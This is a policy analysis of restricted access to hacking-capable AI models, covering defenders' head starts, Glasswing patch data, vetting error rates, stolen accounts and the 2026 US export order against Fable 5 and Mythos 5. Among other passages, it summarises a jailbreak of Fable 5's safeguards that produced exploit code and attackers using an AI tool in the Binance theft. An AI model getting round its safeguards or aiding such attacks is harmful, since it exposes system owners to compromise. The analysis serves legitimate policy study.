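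The gap is clearer for writing exploits, which matters more to an attacker. In July, British and American officials gave several models 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the most capable models turned an average of 20 of them into exploits that let an attacker run any program on the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. At that point, restricting access to the models best at writing exploits withheld an ability that attackers couldn't get by downloading a model.

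The marginal-risk argument therefore works better against restrictions on finding flaws than against restrictions on exploiting them. It also has to be reassessed with every release, because a skill that only one company sells in April may be free by November.

### What a head start is worth

A head start is the time between the day defenders get a model and the day anyone can use a comparable one without safeguards. Its value depends on how many systems defenders can patch in that time.

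Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in each of 10,000 systems. Checking the flaws and writing patches takes two months, so nobody can install a patch during that time. After that, half of the remaining owners install the patch every two months. If the head start lasts *H* months, the initial delay is *d* months and the number of unpatched systems halves every *h* months, the share patched in time is 1 − 2^(−(*H* − *d*)/*h*) when *H* is greater than *d*. The second column of results below assumes both steps take twice as long. All the figures are invented.

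| Head start | Fast patching (*d* = 2, *h* = 2) | Slow patching (*d* = 4, *h* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% | 0% |
| 5 months | 65% | 16% |
| 7 months | 82% | 41% |
| 12 months | 97% | 75% |

With slow patching and a seven-month head start, owners fix 41% of systems. Five more months would raise this to 75%, but fast patching would raise it to 82% in the original seven months. A developer that can't extend its head start can still make better use of it by paying people to check flaws and write fixes.

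In the same example, an owner without access is worse off than an owner with access, but no worse off than under open release. With open release, owners and attackers get the tool on the same day, and with fast patching the average system is exposed for 4.9 months before its owner patches it. A seven-month head start cuts the average exposure to about half a month for owners with access. Owners without access are still exposed for an average of 4.9 months, but their exposure starts seven months later.

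That result depends on attackers having nothing comparable during the head start. If Schneier is right that they do, an excluded owner is also exposed for the extra seven months, and the restriction has only kept the tool from someone who needed it. This is why the two sides can disagree about whether the gatekeeper has harmed an excluded hospital.

In practice, a system owner without access to the AI tool still benefits when a supplier with access fixes software they both use. But attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw, so anyone slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

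### What Glasswing found, and how much got fixed

By 22 May, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, a web-security company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic reported in October at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds from partners between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source code. Of these, more than 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical. Only some partners had answered Anthropic's survey, and the company expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

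Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic's May update gave no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed in their own code. Companies can fix flaws quickly in their own code, as Mozilla did. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks using Opus 4.7, a public model, so those fixes did not depend on restricted access.

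The best figures are for open-source software, because Anthropic publishes them. On 2 November the dashboard from Anthropic (2026) showed the following totals.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
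| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because the usual 90 days before publication had barely started. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the May figure covers only serious flaws, but after nearly seven months maintainers had clearly not caught up. Many users may also not have installed the patches counted on the dashboard.

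Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, counts even fewer. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared them with all 37,966 candidates, and called the result a "staggering failure". That is unfair, because nobody had reported most of those candidates to the people who would have to fix them. The difference between 217 and 629 is a better reason for concern. Garrity had found a similar mismatch in September. Outsiders can't check a programme's results if its records are inconsistent.

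He is also right to question how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that, where both Claude and a maintainer had rated a flaw, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner and confirmed six, all of low severity. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of real findings is much higher partly because the outside firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer already knew about it or does not plan to fix it.

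By November, Garrity had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. He thinks this undermines the company's warnings. It might, but the number would also be low if defenders had patched the dangerous flaws in time.

For most of these flaws, the slow part was human work. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Extra months would help only if more people used them to write patches. Opening the model to everyone could make the queue longer, since thousands of new users would report many of the same flaws. Even with one company reporting, duplicates were common enough that Anthropic had to lower its November totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

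### How long the head start lasts

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding the older closed model that a new open one matches and counting the time between their releases. AISI did this for hacking, with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Mozilla's report gives the research group Epoch AI's average for general ability and Mozilla's own estimate based on how long a task a model can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared benchmark scores in early December.

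| Comparison | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| General ability | Average | About 4 months |
| Length of task | Average | 4.4 months |
| Benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Benchmark scores | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

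AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly better than the results suggest. They were also much cheaper. A long run against the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Low prices help small defenders but also let criminals try many more targets.

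Open models' average lag may be a poor guide after a sudden jump in ability. GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability that AISI had measured. The institute warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat that jump on the same schedule.

Tests of Kimi K3 provided early evidence in July on whether restriction buys time. In the joint British and American test, it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so six and seven times. Irregular, which tests models for hacking ability, found that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At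 the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model of any kind had solved one.

Axios had reported in June that two security evaluations found Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. The joint test is better evidence because it came later and its exploit tasks were hard enough to separate the models. But the officials had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker who can't get approval has to use the versions with safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The weaker open model may therefore already have been more useful to that attacker.

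US officials say Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). If so, Anthropic's filters may have helped keep the copy weak at hacking, since a filtered model gives few hacking answers to copy. The head start gained by restricting access would then depend partly on how well the public version's safeguards work.

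Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, was out by 3 December, six months after Anthropic predicted that competitors would catch up in 6 to 12 months. Its 93-day lag is based on benchmark scores, which can't show whether it matches everything Mythos Preview could do in April, especially in long attacks, where open models have been weakest. Even so, defenders would be unwise to count on having the full 12 months.

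Anthropic has released stronger models since April, and each one gives defenders a new head start on flaws that older models couldn't find. If open models now follow about three months later, as Raschka's figure suggests, the first row of the invented table applies. Restriction would still buy time, but only defenders who patch quickly could make much use of it.

### Filtering the training data

Users can remove an open model's refusals, so a developer may do better to leave dangerous material out of its training data, which gives users less to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this on small models by filtering out text related to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, though they could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt.

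Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out of a model than the particular facts needed for a biological weapon, because writing an exploit requires mostly the same understanding of code that makes a model good at programming. Filtering also takes as much of the skill from defenders as from attackers. It might still delay a dangerous open model by a few weeks or months, which is worth something when the whole head start is so short.

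### Who was left out

The eleven outside partners Anthropic named in April were all American, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. A foreign bank that wasn't on the unpublished part of the list had to wait at least until June, when Anthropic added organisations in more than 15 countries. A small water utility probably waited longer. In August Anthropic began running scans with Mythos 5 for customers of its business product, Claude Enterprise, and in October it opened applications for direct access.

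A utility approved on the first day of applications got direct access six months after the launch partners. If K3.1 Pro, which was out by 3 December, counts as comparable to Mythos Preview, the utility's head start was less than two months. Even with the fast patching in the invented example, that is too short to fix anything. The utility could have searched its code with a weaker public model while it waited, so the wait delayed only the discovery of flaws that such a model would miss. The measurable harm so far is lost time, and nobody has shown that a particular foreign bank or utility suffered a break-in because it lacked access.

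Open-source maintainers could apply for Anthropic's models through a separate programme, but many of them mainly experienced Glasswing as extra work. By November they had received reports of 5,087 flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these directly, without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers preferred that. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then had to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. New duties to report vulnerabilities under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September (The Next Web, 2026). A few paid colleagues would help these maintainers more than greater access to the model would.

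Hugging Face, the repository of AI code, used open models to fend off an attack, although it took real effort, The Decoder reported. A company in the middle of an attack can't wait two weeks for an AI developer to review its application, so an open model it already has may be more useful than a better one it would have to request.

The June order's main harm to allied governments was to their confidence that they could rely on American models. It applied by nationality, so it treated a British hospital and a hostile intelligence service alike, and allies learned that they could lose an American model overnight. RUSI expects this to push them towards building their own. The European Commission had just announced a technology sovereignty package, and a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would help design a "fully sovereign" British model. There were other reasons for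 these projects too, and they will take years and a lot of money to produce anything close to the frontier.

Countries that can't afford this may turn to open models, and many of the best are Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. If American restrictions lead more customers to choose Chinese models, Chinese developers will have more reason to keep publishing strong ones, and the next head start could be shorter.

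## How well vetting identifies trustworthy users

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only if the gatekeeper can tell them from attackers. In April OpenAI gave "strong KYC and identity verification" as examples of the clear, objective criteria it wanted to use. KYC (know-your-customer) checks are what banks run on people who open accounts. They are good at establishing who someone is, but a developer mostly needs to know what that person will do, which it has to guess from indirect evidence.

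### Facts and predictions

A government ID and a live selfie can show that an applicant is probably the person named on the ID. A company register can confirm that her employer exists, and a sanctions list can show whether the government forbids business with either of them. Security practices are harder to check, because the developer usually relies on a certificate or a signed statement.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a more thorough check for customers who want advanced computing power. The customer declares its line of business, what it plans to run and where, and acknowledges which uses are forbidden. An accredited auditor can then compare the declaration with company filings, annual reports and financial statements. This would expose a furniture importer that wanted to design DNA sequences, but not a dishonest scientist at a real biotechnology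 company, whose declaration would match the records.

Vetting has to predict a user's intent and future conduct. A researcher who has reported software flaws responsibly for ten years will probably report the next one too, and a developer is right to count this in her favour. But a skilled attacker can find out what evidence the developer looks for and then buy or forge it, and honest beginners have no record. A developer that relies heavily on past work will therefore tend to admit established people, who are easier to check but not necessarily more honest.

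### A base-rate example

Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a restricted model and 100 of them are malicious. Vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. (These figures are invented.) The developer admits 10 malicious applicants and refuses 4,995 honest ones, about 55 for each malicious applicant stopped. Fewer than 2% of the people it refuses are malicious.

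The ratio is this bad because few applicants are attackers. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were attackers, the same check would refuse only 5.5 honest people for each attacker it stopped.

Whether 55 is too many depends on how much harm an attacker could do with the model. Suppose each refusal costs an honest applicant $10,000 in lost work and unfixed flaws. The table gives the total cost of three policies.

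| Harm done by each admitted attacker | Admit everyone | Vet applicants | Admit nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10 million | $51 million | $999 million |
| $10 million | $1 billion | $150 million | $999 million |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion | $999 million |

Vetting is the cheapest policy when each attacker would do between about $555,000 and $95 million of harm. Below that range, wrongful refusals cost more than the attacks vetting prevents. Above it, the ten attackers who get through do so much damage that the developer should withhold the model from everyone until it has a much better check. Many criminal hackers would do harm within this range, while someone who started a pandemic would do far more. A check good enough for a hacking tool could therefore be much too weak for a virology tool, even with the same error rates.

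The table also assumes that refused attackers can't simply download a comparable tool.

Anthropic allows a second attempt after a week. If the errors in the example are random and everyone who was refused tries once more, the number of honest people refused falls from 4,995 to about 250, but the number of attackers admitted rises from 10 to 19. Allowing the second attempt is worthwhile only if each attacker would do less than about $5 million of harm. Real errors are rarely random, though. An honest researcher who failed for lack of an employer will probably fail again, while an attacker can improve her forged documents.

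Developers also have a reason to refuse too many people, because admitting an attacker usually draws more publicity than rejecting a hospital. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggested that fear of liability might make developers hesitate to grant broad access to risky cyber abilities. It proposed a *safe harbour*, which would legally protect developers that follow an agreed scheme.

The 90% is the hardest number to estimate, because a developer can count its refusals but not the malicious users it approved and never caught. One way to estimate it is to submit fake applications. In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, invented a company and applied for a licence to buy radioactive materials. The federal regulator granted it within 28 days. The investigators also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when it planned to visit their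 premises. Developers could run similar tests on their own vetting, although visiting thousands of applicants would be impractical.

### Banks

American banks must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, verify her identity, and check her name against sanctions lists. If the customer is a company, the bank generally must also identify its real owners. Banks then monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government.

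*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending know-your-customer (KYC) checks to buyers of the computing power used to train AI, based partly on the rules against money laundering. Those rules are a discouraging model if the aim is to stop most criminals. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized much less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. The estimate is old and very rough, reflects the work of police and courts as well as banks, and leaves out crimes that people gave up on because they couldn't hide the money. Still, the fact that every bank uses KYC doesn't show that it works well.

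Bank staff can also defeat the checks. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said one network moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. An AI developer's reviewers could also be bribed, since access to a restricted model may be worth a lot to a criminal.

Customers have little chance to correct a bank's mistakes. American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them as suspicious, so someone who loses an account may never learn why. The secrecy keeps criminals from hiding evidence, but it also means the bank rarely hears from honest customers it misjudged.

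Banks also have an advantage over AI developers because a transfer leaves a record at both ends, and one bank may notice what the other missed. A developer can't see what happens to an exploit once a user has copied it out of a chat.

### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may work with organisms and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. Laboratories have to register, and the FBI checks each person who needs access. At the end of 2024, the programme had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved individuals.

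The aim is to keep these materials from people "who might intend to misuse them", according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. But the FBI electronically searches records for legal restrictions, such as being a fugitive or having a serious criminal conviction. In 2004, guidance from the CDC, the US public health agency, also listed involvement with terrorist groups, which comes closest to intent. Because the check relies on records, someone with a clean record who secretly planned to misuse the materials would pass.

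In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about one refusal for every 234 approvals. The most common reason was being in the country unlawfully, which accounted for 7 of the 18 refusals. There were 17 refusals in 2023. Refused applicants can appeal in writing.

The refusal rate is so low partly because laboratories have already chosen the people they put forward. An AI developer that accepts applications from the public doesn't benefit from this earlier screening. The closest equivalent is an employer applying for its own security team. This is a good reason to trust such applications more than individual ones, though doing so disadvantages researchers without an employer.

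Since 2003 the programme has had no reported illness or death among the general public from work in its laboratories. This excellent safety record is weak evidence of how well the FBI's check detects bad intent. People who want to start an epidemic are extremely rare, so a much worse check might have had the same result. The programme also does far more than vet people. In 2024 its staff carried out 196 inspections, approved 231 transfers of dangerous material, and told the FBI about 14 matters that might need investigation.

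In the worst known American case, anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had mailed them. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker was an insider with decades of legitimate work and every formal qualification. The government has since required laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access and to continue assessing them afterwards.

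### Researchers and confidential data

The UK has a scheme to accredit researchers who want to study confidential records about people, such as tax or health data. Applicants need suitable qualifications or experience, and must take a course, pass a test and sign a declaration. This establishes that they understand the rules but not that they will always follow them, and the scheme doesn't depend on their always doing so.

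The scheme uses a framework called the *Five Safes*, in which "safe people" is only one part. A panel decides whether the project serves the public ("safe projects"). Staff remove names and other direct identifiers from the records ("safe data"). The researcher works on a secure system from which she can't copy files ("safe settings"). Staff check her results before releasing them ("safe outputs"), so even a dishonest researcher would have trouble stealing much.

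AI developers already use some of these ideas. OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from listed internet addresses, which is a kind of safe setting. Anthropic lets a security firm's clients receive finished results that staff have reviewed, which resembles the check on outputs. But unlike a table of average incomes, which is harmless once staff have checked it, a working exploit is dangerous in the form a security tester needs.

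In the European Union, outside researchers can request unpublished data from big online platforms to study risks to society, under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) call those who qualify "vetted researchers". Independent national authorities assess the applications and act as go-betweens with the platforms, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Applicants must disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results, and they get only the data the research needs, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* from HAKOM, the Croatian regulator.

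An official can check most of these criteria. A promise to publish also makes misuse riskier, because other people will see what the researcher did with the data. Security testers could similarly promise to report the flaws they find, though they would have to wait for patches before publishing.

By 20 May 2026, more than six months after the scheme opened, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The day before, officials had met the platforms to help get the first requests moving (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A scheme that has admitted nobody has no misuse to report, so a developer could easily mistake this kind of delay for good security. A delay of months is annoying for social media research, but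 it could use up the entire head start for a hospital with unpatched scanners.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described their own rejected request so that later applicants could learn what to expect. A bank customer who was never told the reason for the bank's decision couldn't do the same.

Researchers can also request public data, and the platforms themselves decide on those applications. The media-research blog snurb.info reports that X rejects about three quarters of them, while TikTok approves about three quarters. A gap this large probably reflects differences between the platforms more than differences in how trustworthy the researchers are, although the two platforms may attract different applicants and some of the available tracking relies on researchers' own reports. Some platforms also demand information that Article 40 doesn't require.

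### Honest people, stolen accounts

Even perfect vetting would only establish that the right person got the account, and someone else may use it later. Attackers began the October theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by tricking real employees, according to the company's incident report, as recounted in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

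In June a Binance engineer downloaded a developer tool the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews at a fake company. The coding test they gave him contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two other developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a script with stolen credentials and began emptying the exchange's wallets.

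The AI tool was internal, not a restricted model like Mythos, but attackers could use the same method against a vetted security team. An identity check would have approved the second engineer, whose identity and job were real. Replacing API keys every week, as Anthropic requires, might not have helped either, because someone who controls an employee's computer can wait for the new key.

Criminals already steal access to ordinary models on a large scale. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group with the security firm Mandiant, describes attackers who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense. Some resell the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company was charged almost $1 million. *Hackers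 hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that automates part of this by taking over exposed models and using them to steal more credentials.

In several of Mandiant's cases, the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had never used. They couldn't do this with a restricted tier, because the developer has to approve the organisation first. They would need to find a company that already had access. Anthropic therefore has a legitimate reason not to name most of Glasswing's members, since attackers could use a public list to choose their targets.

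### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In the clearest reported case of outsiders using a restricted model, a handful of people in a private chat on the messaging service Discord began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg account summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used his access and guessed where the model was, helped by details about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Two weeks later the group was still using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

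Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no sign that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. These statements do not confirm every detail of Bloomberg's story. If the story is right, stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have prevented the access, because it came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

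David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. Small individual risks add up across a group that large. If, to use invented figures again, each of 5,000 people had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. With 20,000 people it would be 98%. Anthropic's later caps on the number of users in its higher tiers therefore make sense even if every user is honest.

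Lindner went further and concluded that China must already have broken in, but that is a guess. The Discord group had a contractor's access and inside information about where to look, so its success doesn't show that a foreign government had also broken in.

### Monitoring after access is granted

Developers can reasonably reply that vetting doesn't have to catch every untrustworthy user if they can see what users do and stop misuse. OpenAI stated in February that its rules still prohibit trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission. A developer that enforces such rules well can vet users less strictly at the start.

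Suppose the developer in the earlier example loosens its vetting so that it admits 50 of the 100 attackers but refuses only 0.5% of honest applicants, or about 500 people. If monitoring then catches 80% of the admitted attackers before they do any harm, 10 remain, the same number as with strict vetting and no monitoring. If monitoring also wrongly suspends 1% of the honest users, another 994 people lose access. That brings the total number of honest people shut out to just under 1,500, compared with 4,995 under strict vetting.

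This works only if the developer acts before the harm happens. In one case Sugue reported, thieves made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours. Binance's attackers took 233 million units of one cryptocurrency within four minutes. A person reviewing the logs the next morning would have been too late in both cases, so some limits have to work automatically. A cap of 10,000 requests a day would have stopped the stolen account after 2% of its requests. Google and Mandiant recommend such quotas, along with spending caps, keys that work only for particular models, and logins that resist phishing.

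Developers may eventually be able to limit what an account can do more reliably than they can with filters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents GRAM, a training method that isolates dual-use knowledge so that different users can get different abilities. One test used an 800-million-parameter model and separate material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a model like this, someone who stole a hospital's security account would get the model's hacking skills but little help with virology. The largest models tested had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than today's strongest models, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber.

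Limits of this kind do little about an insider who abuses the ability his job requires. The dishonest contractor imagined earlier, who plans to sell the flaws he finds, would make the same requests as his honest colleagues, so reviewers couldn't pick out his requests by their wording in the logs. If reviewers also had a list of the systems his employer had permission to test, they could question any work on other software. But if he sold only flaws from systems on the list, the logs would look normal, and the developer might not learn of the sales until someone used one of the flaws. Closing his account at that point wouldn't take back the exploit.

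## How government review worked in 2026

Officials objected to a developer's choice of users even before the president's June order on AI. In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, for a total of roughly 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House opposed the plan, citing security and a shortage of computing power. The second reason did not concern whether the new users could be trusted. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint". On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number officials had objected to. It isn't clear whether officials had changed their minds or Anthropic went ahead anyway.

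Ten days later the government used a legal power instead of an objection.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release.

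On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any compete with Anthropic.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and wouldn't say what the threat was. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including those it employed, access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt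 criminal and civil penalties" for violations. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic cut everyone off because it couldn't check its customers' nationality. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order more visible, but Anthropic faced criminal penalties and so also had good reason not to guess which customers were foreign.

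### What Amazon's researchers had found

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking for help with ordinary code repair. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. The report described using the jailbreak to find a few minor flaws that were already public.

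On 30 June, after two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Anthropic's staff then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

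Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it did get some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, though it's unclear how many had read the report.

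The government's best technical argument is that a gap in the filters matters more when the model behind them is stronger. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they hadn't passed the capability threshold set by Mythos. Amazon's researchers found a gap within three days of the launch, and others might have widened it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been "overly confident" and should have paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. The worry is reasonable, but officials haven't published evidence that the method gave access to abilities only Mythos had.

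Anthropic trained a new classifier against the method, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the new classifier probably did little to reduce the danger. It may have mattered more as a change officials could cite when they lifted the controls.

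### Three reasons for one order

Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, which Reuters saw. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* mentioned another concern, that a group linked to China had already accessed Mythos.

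These reasons can all be true, since a foreign intelligence service might well use a jailbreak. But they need different remedies. If Fable 5's filters have a gap, the developer should fix it. Mythos 5 already had some filters turned off, so its vetted users didn't need a jailbreak, and cutting off their access didn't address Amazon's finding. Shutting down Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials believed that a foreign group had gained access to it. In that case Anthropic needed to find the compromised accounts, and a new classifier on Fable 5 wouldn't have helped.

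In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his office had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, so any test of Amazon's method in that time must have been very quick. Officials may have relied on tests from before the launch, but if Anthropic's sources are right, those tests hadn't led anyone to object.

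### Export law and hosted models

Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can notify a company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this an *"is informed" letter*. BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). BIS doesn't need other departments to approve these letters, and Kessler confirmed that none had reviewed this one.

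*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers that Lutnick cited. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Under a separate regulation, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

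Lutnick stretched these powers in two ways. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but he applied it to foreign nationals from every country, whatever they used the models for. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS control remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked this power.

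Under US export law, an engineer who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California may count as exporting it to the colleague's home country. This is called a *deemed export*, and it applies only if she "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic releases no technology to ordinary users, because they receive answers but never see the weights or source code.

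The government could reply that customers can still copy a hosted model by training their own model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that, under the rules, giving a foreign national in the US a finished program isn't a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code. This reading of the rules is convincing, but copying is still a real danger and a good reason for Congress to decide whether the law should cover it.

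On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether access to a hosted model is an export. Until a court does, Commerce can send the same kind of letter to another developer.

### From nationality to a list

Nationality is almost useless for predicting what a user will do. Anthropic's foreign engineers failed this test, but the dishonest contractor imagined earlier would have passed it if he were American. A foreign intelligence service could also pass it by using an account stolen from an American. Axios noted that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, so the people newly barred were mostly citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in the United States.

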